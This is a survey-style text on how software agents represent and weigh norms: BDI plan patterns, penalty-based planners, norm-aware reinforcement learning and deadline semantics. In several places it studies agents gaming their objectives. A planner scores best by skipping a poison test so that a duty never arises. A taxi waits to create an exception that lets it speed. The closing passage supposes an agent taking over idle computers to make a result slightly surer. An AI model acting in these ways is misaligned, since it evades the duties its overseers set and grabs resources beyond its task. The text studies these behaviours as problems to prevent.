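Both languages require changes to the underlying BDI interpreter. According to Winikoff and colleagues, neither lets an agent comply with a norm by adding a step to an existing plan, such as buying a ticket before boarding a train. The scheduler can only keep the journey or drop it.

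## How does an agent add steps to comply, or decide to violate?

A traveller can obey a railway's rules by adding a step, buying a ticket, instead of cancelling the journey. In 2026, Winikoff and colleagues published a way to use existing BDI languages, without changing the interpreter, to program agents that can add such steps. The agents can also break a norm after considering the consequences, or switch to another plan because of the norm.

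### Turning a norm into a goal

The agent in their example has to get to work. Its library contains four plans: walking (if the distance is short), using a ride-sharing service, driving (if it has a car) and taking public transport. The public transport plan is to go to the station, board the train, wait until it arrives and get off. The plan has no step for buying a ticket, so the agent travels without one and does not know that it is violating a norm.

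To make the agent norm-aware, the programmer divides the norm into five parts, following a scheme by Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, and uses each part in a different place:

| Part of the norm | In the example | Use in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it applies to | Paying passengers | A condition on the plans for the norm |
| "Must" or "must not" | Must | Determines the pattern of those plans |
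| What it requires | Buying a ticket | The content of the plan that complies |
| When it applies | When riding public transport | Shows where to connect the norm to the agent's other plans |
| What happens otherwise | A fine | The cost of the plan that violates the norm |

The norm itself becomes a goal with three plans:

- **Violate:** The agent is a paying passenger and does nothing.
- **Conform:** The agent is a paying passenger and buys a ticket.
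- **Not applicable:** The agent is not a paying passenger and does nothing.

The programmer then links the public transport plan to this goal. In Jason, one line of code pauses the journey just before the agent sets off for the station, makes the agent deal with the norm, and then resumes the journey. In a language without this feature, the programmer can add the norm goal to the transport plan as an extra step. The interpreter handles it like any other subgoal, so an agent that decides to conform buys the ticket as part of the journey.

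The link to the norm has to come while the agent can still comply. If the railway sells tickets online, the link can come before the agent leaves home, but if only the station sells them, it belongs between arriving there and boarding. An agent that first considered the norm on a train without a ticket machine could only violate it.

The example treats the norm as a duty to perform an action (buying a ticket), although the norm's original wording requires a state (having a valid ticket). An agent with a monthly pass would therefore buy another ticket unless the programmer added a check. Winikoff and colleagues also provide a pattern for norms that require a state. The conforming plan contains a subgoal such as "have a valid ticket", and the agent uses its other plans to achieve it.

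### Choosing whether to comply

In this method, each option has "valuings", concrete features that count for or against it, such as being fast, being sustainable or costing a certain amount. The agent's preferences are rules for comparing the valuings of two options, and they can depend on more general values, such as concern for the public good.

If val(p) stands for the valuings of plan p, then p is a best plan when the agent prefers no available alternative p′ to it:

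best(p) ≡ ¬∃p′ : pref(val(p′), val(p))

The preferences do not have to rank every pair of options, so there may be several best plans. But they must not form a cycle. If the agent preferred walking to driving, driving to the train, and the train to walking, it would have no best plan to choose.

The preferences need not be numerical either. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues had used a more numerical version of the idea in *No Pizza for You*, where a care robot chooses a meal for its user. The robot adds up weighted scores for values such as health, wealth and sustainability, so a large gain on one can make up for a loss on another.

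The commuting agent compares speed first and uses cost only to break ties. If it values sustainability, it treats sustainable options as one step faster, which puts the medium-speed train level with a car. Driving costs 2, a shared ride costs 3 and a train ticket costs 1. The expected cost of travelling without a ticket is 1.5, an estimate based on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught.

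The agent multiplies the cost of the ticket by a factor a, because the money supports a public service. This factor is below 1 if the agent values such spending, and 1 or more if it does not. An agent on its way to the train buys a ticket if

a × 1 < 1.5

Winikoff and colleagues report these results for an agent that lives too far from work to walk:

| Situation | Factor a | What the agent does |
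|---|---|---|
| Does not value sustainability, has a car | Irrelevant | Drives |
| Does not value sustainability, has no car | Irrelevant | Shares a ride |
| Values sustainability, does not need a ticket | Irrelevant | Takes the train |
| Values sustainability | 0.5 | Buys a ticket and takes the train |
| Values sustainability | 2 | Takes the train without a ticket |
| Values sustainability, has a car, driving costs less than usual | 1 | Drives |

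In the last case, the norm changes the agent's choice of transport. An agent that ignored the norm would treat the train as free and take it. The norm-aware agent counts the ticket or the fine as a cost of taking the train. It drives because driving costs less than either, which at these prices means less than 1.

The agent that violates the norm has unusual preferences. It travels without a ticket only if it regards money paid to the railway as more than 1.5 times as costly as other money. An agent that gave public spending no special treatment would have a = 1, which is less than 1.5, so it would still buy the ticket.

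In this example, concern for the public good also just lowers the ticket's cost to the agent. If the railway stopped checking tickets and the expected fine fell to zero, the ticket would still cost the public-spirited agent 0.5, so it would travel without one. Winikoff and colleagues list damage to the agent's reputation as another consequence of a violation, but the example's preferences do not use it. The method would let a programmer write a preference for complying even when nobody checks.

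A higher fine may not persuade an agent to buy a ticket. Suppose an agent with a car values sustainability but has a = 2.5. At an expected fine of 1.5, it takes the train without a ticket. If the expected fine rises to 3, the agent drives, because driving counts as 2, which is less than the fine or the 2.5 for a ticket. It no longer violates the norm, but the railway sells no more tickets and there is another car on the road.

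The agent chooses between complying and violating when it reaches the link, and may have to choose again if a plan fails. In a variation on the example, norms limit working from home to three days a week and favour attending certain meetings in person. The agent sets out for the office to avoid violating one of these norms, but the journey fails and it is running late for a meeting. It considers being on time more important than complying, so it works from home and violates the norm.

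Valuings could also help an agent explain such a decision, which would be useful to an institution that checks an agent's reasons before waiving a sanction. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues describe two surveys in *Why Bad Coffee?* in which people ranked explanations of an agent's behaviour. In the first, 109 people judged explanations of where an agent got its coffee. They preferred explanations that made a specific comparison, such as that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's, and explanations that combined valuings and beliefs. In the second, the presence of valuings had the strongest association with a high ranking. Neither survey asked about broken norms, so people might judge explanations of violations differently.

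### Comparison with earlier systems

The table below shows how Winikoff and colleagues assess their own method and seven earlier approaches, using features they chose. NBDI and ν-BDI are BDI architectures extended to reason about norms. Social commitments are promises agents make to one another.

| Approach | Adds steps | Can knowingly violate a norm | Considers norms when choosing plans | Works in unmodified BDI languages |
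|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck's 2009 design | No | No | Only by suppressing plans | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The 2026 method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. Meneguzzi and Luck's agents and N-2APL agents both adopt obligations as goals, so they can add the ticket purchase as a separate task, but they have no special way to insert it at the right point in the journey. Yan and colleagues describe NBDI as filtering out actions or desires that would violate norms, which fits poorly with its "yes" for knowing violation. JaCaMo also has a "yes" there, although it leaves all reasoning about norms to the programmer.

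### Why prohibitions can be harder than duties

In this method, positive duties are easy to express, but norms that forbid a state are hard. Prohibitions are usually the simple case because a filter can enforce them. According to Yan and colleagues, most architectures handle norms by preventing agents from taking actions that violate them.

To fulfil an obligation, a BDI agent needs just one plan that brings about the required state, and its library lists plans by the goals they serve. Respecting a prohibition on a state is harder, because the agent has to work out whether the plan it is considering would produce that state as a side effect, perhaps several steps later. BDI platforms do not normally look ahead in this way. N-2APL can check for forbidden states because its programmers list the expected effects of every action.

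Forbidden actions are easier to handle. If a norm bans phone calls on trains, the programmer replaces each such call in the agent's plans with a link to the norm. The programmer then puts the call in the plan for violating the norm and makes the plan for conforming do nothing. The programmer must also make sure no later step depends on a call the agent may have skipped.

For forbidden states, Winikoff and colleagues suggest banning the action that leads to the state. "Do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "If you have no ticket, do not board the train." They say that the two norms are not equivalent but the substitution often works. It would fail if, for example, the agent's ticket expired while the train was delayed, because the agent would enter the forbidden state when it was already on board.

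An agent can also simulate its future before it commits to a goal. The Jason agent in *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts*, by Hübner, Yan and colleagues, runs a copy of itself in a model of the environment and the norms. If the copy violates a norm, the agent searches its existing options for a sequence that avoids the violation, and drops the goal if there is none.

In the test, the agent crosses a grid on which the shortest path leads through a restricted traffic zone. When the ban begins after step 10, the agent travels through the zone and leaves by then, which is faster than going all the way round. When the ban applies only at the start, the agent waits six steps and then takes the direct path.

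This foresight requires an accurate model of the environment, and the environment must change only when the agent acts. Simulating the agent's preferred course takes time proportional to the number of steps, but searching for alternatives can take exponential time. The agent also never decides to violate a norm.

An agent that combines foresight with knowing violation would probably need a modified programming language. Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, extended the Jason interpreter to run an earlier version of their agent.

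### How well the method has held up

The evidence for the 2026 method is one small working program and several variations on it. In one variation, children under five and off-peak passengers aged 65 or over need no ticket. This change requires only a new definition of a paying passenger. Another variation adds a norm that people entitled to cheaper tickets must carry a card to prove it. This norm has four plans instead of three, because a passenger can violate it either by buying no ticket or by buying a cheap one without carrying the card.

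Winikoff and colleagues argue that these changes show that the method is flexible, because they leave nearly all the existing code unchanged. But the designers made the changes themselves, in a program they knew well. They have not yet built a larger system or measured how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down.

Placing the links may be the hardest part in a larger program. The programmer has to find every point where a norm could matter, and an agent with a missing link would again violate the norm unknowingly. Software could find these points if it were given the effects of the agent's actions, which are also needed to handle forbidden states. Winikoff and colleagues doubt that specifying those effects just to place the links would be worth the effort.

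The programmer also has to know the norms in advance. A norm introduced while the agent is running would require new plans, and the designers leave this for later work. N-Jason's robot, by contrast, could respond to an unexpected fire alarm.

### Duties that no plan triggers

To place a link for an obligation, the programmer looks through the agent's existing plans for the point where the norm applies. This works well for train tickets, which matter only to someone taking a train, but less well for a duty to help strangers. An agent's plan for walking to work, for example, has no step that involves a stranger who has collapsed in the street, so the programmer would find no natural place for the link.

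Ordinary BDI languages can still express the duty because, as de Silva and colleagues note, their plans can also respond to changes of belief. A programmer could write a plan that starts when the agent comes to believe that someone nearby has collapsed. The plan would pause the walk and post "help this person" as a norm goal. The agent would then choose between helping and walking on, or use the "not applicable" plan if the duty did not apply.

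Some agent programming languages have maintenance goals for continuing duties, such as keeping a fire exit clear. These goals make the agent act whenever the required state no longer holds or is about to end. For example, a robot might recharge when its battery drops below 20%.

The agent would still need a reason to help the stranger. The method uses the norm's penalty to determine how bad a violation is, and there may be no penalty for walking past. Helping would make the agent late, so an agent with the commuter's preferences would walk on. The programmer would have to add a valuing such as "may save a life" to the plan for helping, along with a preference that ranks it above speed and cost.

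Some duties have no obvious triggering event. A person who ought to give to charity from time to time may never face a day on which a donation is due. A programmer could make the duty arise every December 1, but would have to choose the date and the amount.

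## What changes when obligations become penalties or rewards?

The commuting agent compares a ticket, a fine and the cost of driving on one scale. Some designers extend this to everything an agent does by giving each duty a number, adding up the numbers for each plan and letting the agent choose the plan with the best total. The agent can then weigh a duty against a desire even if nobody has ranked the two, but the outcome depends on what the numbers stand for and who chose them.

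### Pricing a violation

In *Nu-BDI* (2012), Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues presented ν-BDI (pronounced roughly "new BDI"), whose agents check norms while filling in the details of a plan. Their example is an emergency plan with three steps: isolate area X, evacuate its people to area Y and reroute traffic through area Z. Suppose the emergency is in area 2, and areas 3 and 6 are unsafe. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the agent to reroute traffic through an area numbered one to three higher than X. The agent attaches each norm to the step it concerns:

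| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Isolate area 2 | None |
| Evacuate to area Y | Y is not 3 or 6 |
| Reroute through area Z | Z is 3, 4 or 5 |

The agent then ranks the possible versions of its plans by utility. A plan's utility is its basic utility plus a benefit for complying with norms, minus a penalty for violating them. An evacuation to area 3 can therefore rank first if it is valuable enough. The designer defines all three quantities, and the paper gives no example values.

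An obligation in ν-BDI mainly restricts how the agent carries out a step that is already in the plan. If a plan contains no rerouting, the duty to reroute has no step to apply to, and the compliance check does not detect the omission. The benefit for compliance could make the agent prefer a plan that includes rerouting, but only among plans that already respond to some event. According to Shams and colleagues, tests of the extended 2015 version found that it required a reasonable amount of computation.

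The planner that Shams and colleagues designed builds its own plans instead of taking them from a library. In symbols, its score for a plan π is

Utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

where g stands for the goals the plan achieves and n for the norms it violates. Whoever writes the problem description sets the values v and the penalties c. Besides the hospital (25 points) and the duty to stop poisoned water (penalty 10), the earthquake scenario includes a survivors' camp worth 18 points and a penalty of 5 for starting to build a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock. The agent has two time units to stop the water after it detects poison.

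The planner does not look for conflicts in advance, but good timing can sometimes avoid one. The hospital needs medics, medicine and water, and fetching the medicine takes three time units. Suppose the agent fetches it from time 0 to 3, detects the poison at time 2 and starts shutting off the water at time 3. The hospital then has everything it needs and is open for one time unit, until the water is off. The plan earns the full 25 points without a penalty, because a goal counts as achieved if its requirements hold at a single moment.

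The agent can also avoid the penalty more easily by never testing the water for poison. In the formal version of the scenario, the test is one of the agent's own actions, and the duty to stop the water arises only after it. A plan that skips the test can therefore earn 25 points by running the hospital without triggering the duty.

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, attach penalty points to an agent's rules. They want experts in the relevant field and in ethics to set the points, though they chose the values in their examples themselves. A planner adds up the points for every rule the agent breaks at every step, so an action that breaks two rules receives a larger penalty than one that breaks only one of them. Leaving out a required action also adds points.

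The main example is a self-driving car on a map with fourteen locations. The car receives more penalty points for more serious violations. On roads with a limit below 55 mph, it receives 1 point for driving more than 5 but less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for 20 mph or more. It also receives 3 points for entering a road marked "Do not enter".

The planner does not add these points to the travel time. It ranks one total above the other, depending on the situation:

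| Mode | What comes first | Penalty points | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Travel time | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | Penalties | 0 | 67 |

On the same journey, in the emergency, the car enters a forbidden road and speeds on all four stretches. Otherwise, it takes a longer route and waits for a stopped school bus.

The scale gives the same penalty to all violations above a certain severity. On one stretch of the emergency route, the car drives at 85 mph where the limit is 45. Driving at 65 would have incurred the same 3 points, and the planner assigns the same travel time to every speed above 55, so its scoring doesn't favor the slower speed.

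### What a sum permits

Suppose the penalty for not writing the promised review is 10 points, and the agent has time either to write it or to work on its own paper. If working on the paper is worth 9 points, the agent writes the review. If it is worth 11, the agent breaks its promise. The agent will break the promise for any gain that exceeds the penalty, even slightly.

Several small gains can have the same effect. Suppose the agent could use the time for twelve errands worth 1 point each. No single errand would outweigh the review, but together they are worth 12 points, so the agent does the errands. Similarly, 1,001 errands would outweigh a more serious duty with a penalty of 1,000. If duties had ordinal priority over desires, no number of errands would outweigh a duty.

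A designer who knows how much the agent can gain can set the penalty high enough to prevent this. If there are at most twenty errands, each worth at most 1 point, a penalty of 21 points always protects the review. If the rewards never run out, no finite penalty is high enough.

Tummala and Inclezan faced a similar problem with their three-point scale, on which failing to stop for pedestrians carried no higher a penalty than driving 20 mph too fast. They suggest a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, for violations that could harm people. A higher penalty alone would not help in an emergency, because the planner prioritizes travel time over penalties of any size, and stopping takes time. So they also add a rule that rejects every plan containing such a violation.

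In one test, pedestrians are crossing the car's route during an emergency. The car approaches at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, stops to let them cross and then speeds off again. An earlier planner that considered only the number of steps drove on without stopping. The new planner took about 4 to 19 seconds to plan each of thirteen short journeys, and a later improvement cut this to about 3 to 6 seconds.

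### Keeping violations separate from rewards

Agents that learn by trial and error raise the same question about sums. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. It gradually learns how much reward to expect from taking action a in state s. A common method, Q-learning, stores this estimate as Q(s, a) and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

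Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The learning rate α determines how much the agent changes its estimate, and γ determines how much later rewards count.

The simplest way to teach such an agent a norm is to subtract a penalty from its reward. Benoît Alcaraz argues against this in his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, because a large enough reward could make a violation worthwhile. He also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, because this would raise a negative reward and a second violation would make no further difference.

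His architecture, π-NoCCHIO, instead gives the agent two estimates, an idea that comes from earlier work by Emery Neufeld. Q<sub>R</sub> is the reward the agent expects, and Q<sub>V</sub> is the number of violations it expects, written as a negative number. The agent first keeps only the actions with the highest Q<sub>V</sub>, then chooses the one with the highest Q<sub>R</sub>.

In one of the thesis's examples, a taxi approaches a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h. It may not stop on the road, because there is a parking space nearby. The last column, added here, shows what would happen if the designer subtracted 10 points for each expected violation:

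| Action | Q<sub>R</sub> | Q<sub>V</sub> | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 | 90 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 | 70 |

π-NoCCHIO drives on at 50 km/h. An agent using the sum would stop on the road, unless the penalty were more than 40 points.

People supply the norms in advance. Each party with an interest in the agent's behaviour, such as a taxi company or the police, has a software model containing its arguments about exceptions. After each action, the system collects the relevant arguments and uses Dung's framework to work out whether the norm applies. For example, a taxi might stop on a city road beside an almost empty car park. The company's model contains the argument that taxis may stop on the road, but the police model contains the counterargument that there is parking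 nearby. The norm therefore applies, and the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

Alcaraz also developed ARIA, an algorithm that learns exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour but must be given the norm itself. He tested it separately on standard datasets. The taxi experiments use a fixed list of arguments, so they do not test the whole process from data to behaviour.

The agent no longer needs the stakeholder models after training. Removing them keeps the company's and the police's information private, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident to check which norms applied. But the trained agent cannot follow a new norm without further training.

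### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a ten-by-ten grid of roads, pavements and walls. A taxi can move in four directions, slowly or fast, and has 60 steps to take one of two passengers to a building. It gains 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each slow step, 0.5 for each fast step and 10 for driving into a wall. One passenger waits on the road and the other at a parking space, where the taxi loses 5 points for a pickup.

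Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop processor. Alcaraz compared a strict version of the agent with one that tolerated a set amount of expected violations, using four versions of the task:

| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 77 points out of a possible 79 |
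| B | Time is free until pickup, and a pickup earns a bonus | The maximum of 140.5 points |
| C | An operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The taxi obeyed the operator |
| D | The pavement offers a shortcut | The strict taxi stayed on the road; the tolerant one took the shortcut |

The taxi learned to avoid violations in the first two versions. It lost two points in version A because it could not detect exactly when morning turned into day and took an unnecessary step back.

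These results show that the agent can learn to follow a few simple norms and still do its job. Alcaraz did not test an agent trained by subtracting a large penalty for violations, so we don't know whether keeping violations separate works better. He says that π-NoCCHIO may not learn properly with deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning that larger problems require. π-NoCCHIO also needs someone to translate what the agent observes into facts such as "on the road", which is hard outside a simple grid.

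### Waiting for an exception

Despite the perfect score, version B led to norm avoidance, because the taxi used an exception for delays to benefit from a delay it had caused itself. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counts as late, and a late taxi may speed. Since there is no penalty for time spent before the pickup, the taxi learned to wait until evening and then drive fast.

To discourage such behaviour, Alcaraz makes the agent keep track of its own responsibility. An agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. His simplest method ranks three aims in this order:

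1. Commit as few violations as possible.
2. Avoid using exceptions for which the agent is responsible.
3. Collect as much reward as possible.

Alcaraz tried this method and two refinements on six small examples. An agent that considered only reward behaved as he wanted in one example. The unrefined method succeeded in four, the first refinement in five and the second in all six.

For example, the simplest method mishandles the case of a car that is allowed to drive on the pavement if the road is blocked. The car uses this exception even though it could take a detour, because it did not cause the obstacle. The first refinement makes it take the detour.

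In the other difficult example, a household energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its best share of a common supply. The system gives some of its share to the neighbours, which Alcaraz counts as a goal in its own right. The first two methods then stop it from buying energy because it caused the exception itself. The second refinement allows the purchase because the system had a legitimate reason for the action that led to the exception.

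Alcaraz built the six examples to represent different kinds of norm avoidance, and nothing in them happens by chance. He says no existing method can guarantee that an agent will not avoid norms. His methods do not cover agents that help one another by creating exceptions.

### Teaching an agent a positive duty

All the norms in these experiments are prohibitions. The taxi picks up passengers because doing so leads to a reward, and the norms only limit how it does the job. Alcaraz's definitions also cover obligations, but not deadlines. An obligation to make p true when q is true counts as violated in every state where q is true and p is not.

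For the reviewing agent, this would make the rule "If the chair has assigned the paper, the review is done" far too demanding. The agent would commit a violation at every step from Wednesday until it finished. To limit the violations, it would have to write the review immediately, even if it was free on Friday morning.

A designer could instead write the rule "If it is five o'clock on Friday, the review is done." The agent could then violate the rule at most once, on Friday. Since Q<sub>V</sub> includes future violations, the agent could learn on Wednesday that some choices would lead to a violation later. Even without a plan library, it would have a reason to start the review.

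Learning this duty could still be much harder than learning not to speed. A taxi receives −1 as soon as it speeds, so it can easily connect the penalty with the action. A reviewing agent that tries actions at random would receive −1 every Friday until it happened to write and submit a whole review. Until then, it would have no evidence that any step helped. A designer could reward the agent for finishing each part, but would then have to make sure it did not collect those rewards without completing the review.

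The same thesis describes a method by Makarova and Abbas that handles positive duties differently. Their agent first learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It then calculates a course of action that completes its mission, reaches the states its obligations require and avoids the forbidden ones. The agent can therefore plan for a duty without first fulfilling it by accident. But it has to store what it learns about every state, which is impractical in a large environment, and the method assumes that the norms do not conflict.

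### Risk and degree

Numbers are most useful when an agent cannot be certain what its actions will lead to. In another example from the thesis, the agent can choose among three actions:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 20 | 1 |
| c | 15 | 0.2 |

An agent that always minimises violations before considering rewards chooses a. It would do so even if c carried only a one-in-a-million risk of a violation, or if the two actions were equally safe and it mistakenly estimated a to be slightly safer. Since almost every real-world action carries some risk, such an agent would rarely compare rewards.

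Alcaraz's tolerant version avoids this by accepting any action whose expected violations are within a set margin of the best available. With a margin of 0.3, it chooses c. But the margin applies to each decision separately, so an agent that made ten such choices could expect two violations.

With a penalty, the agent would weigh the risk in every choice. Action c offers 5 more points than a in return for 0.2 expected violations, so the agent would choose c only if the penalty for a violation were below 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25 points. The designer can use the penalty to set how much risk a given reward justifies, whereas a strict ranking permits either no additional risk or any amount of it.

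Numbers can also represent how badly and how often an agent breaks a norm. Under a ranking that puts punctuality above the speed limit, driving 6 mph over the limit counts the same as driving 40 mph over, unless the designer writes separate norms for them. Because penalties add up, three minor reviews can outweigh a major one, which N-2APL's ranking does not allow.

Designers can combine numbers with rankings and fixed limits. Tummala and Inclezan suggest a mode in which the car chooses the plan with the fewest penalty points among those that meet a deadline. Their rule against endangering people still applies, but it would leave the car with no plan if every option put someone at risk. For such cases, they propose replacing the rule with an instruction to minimise these violations before considering anything else.

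## What keeps an adopted duty from becoming an unbounded objective?

If an agent put minimising violations before everything else, its duty would be an unbounded objective, because the agent would always have a reason to do more to make a violation less likely. The duty to review a paper seems more modest, since it arises only when the chair assigns the paper and ends when the review is in. Some duties also lapse at a deadline. The agent has other things to do as well, and it usually settles for a workable plan without looking for the best one. Some of these limits come from the idea of an obligation, but others come from the agent's design and could be lost in a different one.

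### One review or as many as possible

For example, two agents might each spend 4 points of effort on every review they write. The first owes one review and loses 10 points if it fails to deliver it, while the second earns 10 points for every review it writes.

| Reviews written | Total for the agent that owes one review | Total for the agent that earns a reward per review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
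| 1 | −4 | 6 |
| 2 | −8 | 12 |
| 3 | −12 | 18 |

The agent with the duty does best by writing one review and stopping, while the agent with the reward gains another 6 points for each review and so has a reason to continue until it runs out of papers or time.

The agent with the duty may still write many reviews, because the general norm stays in force and the chair, who controls the number, can assign a new paper whenever the agent finishes one. But unlike an agent rewarded for each review, this agent has no reason to seek more papers or to split one review into three short ones.

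### How a duty begins and ends

*A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) gives the clearest definitions of when a duty starts and ends. In its framework, a norm creates a duty only if the norm's condition is true and the required state does not exist yet. The duty ends as soon as that state comes about, even after the deadline.

An obligation to bring about a state ends once that state exists, because nothing remains to be done. A condition limiting where the obligation applies is less essential. Dignum and colleagues represent an unconditional obligation as one whose condition is always true, so a norm's author can easily write a duty that applies everywhere.

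A duty can also return after the agent has fulfilled it. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk prove that this happens whenever a norm that creates the duty applies again. Suppose the norm's condition is "the chair has assigned the paper", which remains true all week. If the conference's server loses the review on Thursday, the condition still holds and the review is missing, so the agent has a new duty with a new deadline. In effect, the agent must keep the review returned for as long as the condition holds. To make a duty arise only once, a designer can use an event as the condition, such as the moment of assignment.

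The opposite mistake ends a duty too early. In another example from Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, someone owes a €50 fine and receives a second one before the first is due. Their system can record both deadlines, but its rule for fulfilment removes every duty with the same content. If the content is just "€50 paid", one payment settles both fines. A reviewer with two papers could likewise fulfil both duties with one review if the content of each is just "a review is in". The designer therefore has to name the particular fine or paper in the duty's content. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), which presents a later logic of deadlines, acknowledges the related problem that its definitions do not allow two obligations with different deadlines at the same time.

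When a duty ends, the agent stops acting on it only if it also drops the intention it formed because of the duty. In BOID, an intention persists only while the desire or obligation behind it still supports it. If the chair withdraws the paper, a BOID agent no longer has a reason to write the review, unless it also wants to write it for its own sake. Dignum and colleagues make a similar point about goals, with the example of someone who wins a lottery and loses the motive to earn money. This limit comes from the agent's design, so a blindly committed agent could finish the review even though nobody needed it.

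### What happens at the deadline

One effect of a deadline is to make a duty more demanding. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk explain that a seller who owes a receipt but has no deadline can always promise to send it later, so nobody can show that they have broken the norm.

Whether a duty lapses at its deadline depends on the norm. A baker who misses the wedding has no further reason to deliver the cake, but a customer who misses the due date on a bill still owes the money. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) therefore treats the duty to pay an invoice within 30 days as having no end date. The duty continues until the customer pays, and the deadline only marks when a violation occurs. A violation may add a duty to pay a fine, which also has no end date.

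Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, calls duties that remain in force after being violated "perdurant". In one example, an Australian telecommunications code requires a supplier to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. A supplier that misses the deadline must still acknowledge the complaint.

An agent's design can override a norm on how long a duty lasts. N-2APL drops every late plan, so it would drop a plan to pay an overdue bill, which is still owed, just as it would drop a plan to deliver a wedding cake after the wedding. It can also keep a goal too long, because Alechina and colleagues give any goal without a stated deadline a deadline of infinity, so the agent pursues it until it succeeds.

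Deadlines can also move. If a fire alarm obliges everyone to leave within ten minutes, the deadline should not restart every second the alarm keeps ringing. But if someone announces over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within ten minutes, then repeats this two minutes later, the deadline arguably does move. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk handle the alarm by letting a norm's first application block later ones, and the announcement by letting a later application cancel an earlier one.

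If renewing an order cancels the earlier deadline, a duty can remain unfulfilled forever without being violated. A teacher could, for example, keep renewing an order to be back in class within ten minutes. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk rule this out by requiring every chain of postponements to be finite. They can then prove that an unfulfilled duty eventually leads to a violation, provided that norms cancel only their own earlier applications. But the requirement is an assumption about the people who issue the norms, and an agent cannot enforce it. A programme chair who extended a deadline every Friday could leave a duty unfulfilled for years without any violation.

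Even a firm deadline limits only how long the agent works, so the agent could still use all its resources on the review before Friday at five.

### Duties to keep something so

The duties discussed so far are achievement obligations, which the agent fulfils by bringing about a state once. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep a state true throughout a period. If an obligation to make o true is in force from time n to time m, Governatori defines the violations as follows:

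- **Achievement:** o is false at every time from n to m.
- **Maintenance:** o is false at some time from n to m.

A single success therefore fulfils an achievement obligation, and a single failure violates a maintenance obligation.

In one example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must keep a positive bank balance for 30 days after opening an account. After ten days of compliance, the customer must still keep the balance positive on the next day. An achievement obligation has a rule that ends it on fulfilment, but a maintenance obligation like this one does not, because nothing the customer does can fulfil it early. It ends on day 30 only because the norm includes that date. Another maintenance obligation, such as a duty to keep a fire exit clear, might have no end date.

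Some maintenance obligations depend on an event outside the agent's control. The Australian code forbids suppliers from pursuing a disputed debt while they know the customer's complaint about it is unresolved and under investigation. Governatori notes that maintenance obligations often express prohibitions like this one.

A duty without an end may still need very little work. The customer with a healthy balance can do nothing for weeks. Maintenance obligations become costly when the state keeps breaking down. Suppose a robot has to clear a fire exit every T minutes and each clearance takes p minutes. The share of its time left for everything else is

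1 − p/T

If the duty takes five minutes of every hour, the robot has about 92% of its time left, but if boxes arrive so fast that the duty takes the whole hour, no time is left.

### When the top-ranked duty never ends

Other motives limit a duty only if they can outrank or outweigh it. If the robot ranks clearing the fire exit first and the job takes the whole hour, it does nothing toward its other goals, no matter how many there are or how urgent they become.

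Duties that can be finished can have the same effect if they arrive fast enough. Suppose an N-2APL agent receives a two-hour emergency every two hours, each with a higher priority than its minor review. The agent finishes every emergency on time but never writes the review.

Indefinite neglect is sometimes right, as when a machine neglects its paperwork to keep a patient breathing. But a fixed order produces the same neglect in a robot that ignores a whole building to attend to one exit. Dignum and colleagues observe that an agent with very limited resources may have to attend mainly to its own desires, because it might otherwise never pursue them.

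A designer could give the duty a budget, such as 30 minutes in every hour. The robot would then leave the exit blocked part of the time, and somebody would have to decide that this was acceptable. A numerical penalty for neglecting the duty would also let the robot pursue other goals whenever they were worth more than the penalty. Either way, the limit comes from numbers the designer chose, and the duty itself still has no end.

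### From 0.99 to 0.999

Soares (2017) argues in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* that a duty the agent can finish may not be safer than an open-ended one if the agent is a strong optimiser. His example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It then gains nothing by making the cauldron overflow or by filling a second one. If it earned a point per bucket, it would have a reason to keep pouring.

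If the broom maximises its expected score, it keeps fetching water even when it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom can still use any spare resources to become slightly surer.

The reviewing agent could behave in the same way. Suppose a finished and submitted review has a 0.99 chance of reaching the chair. By sending copies through other servers and taking over idle computers to monitor them, the agent could raise this to 0.999. If failure costs 10 points, the extra effort is worth

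(0.999 − 0.99) × 10 = 0.09 points

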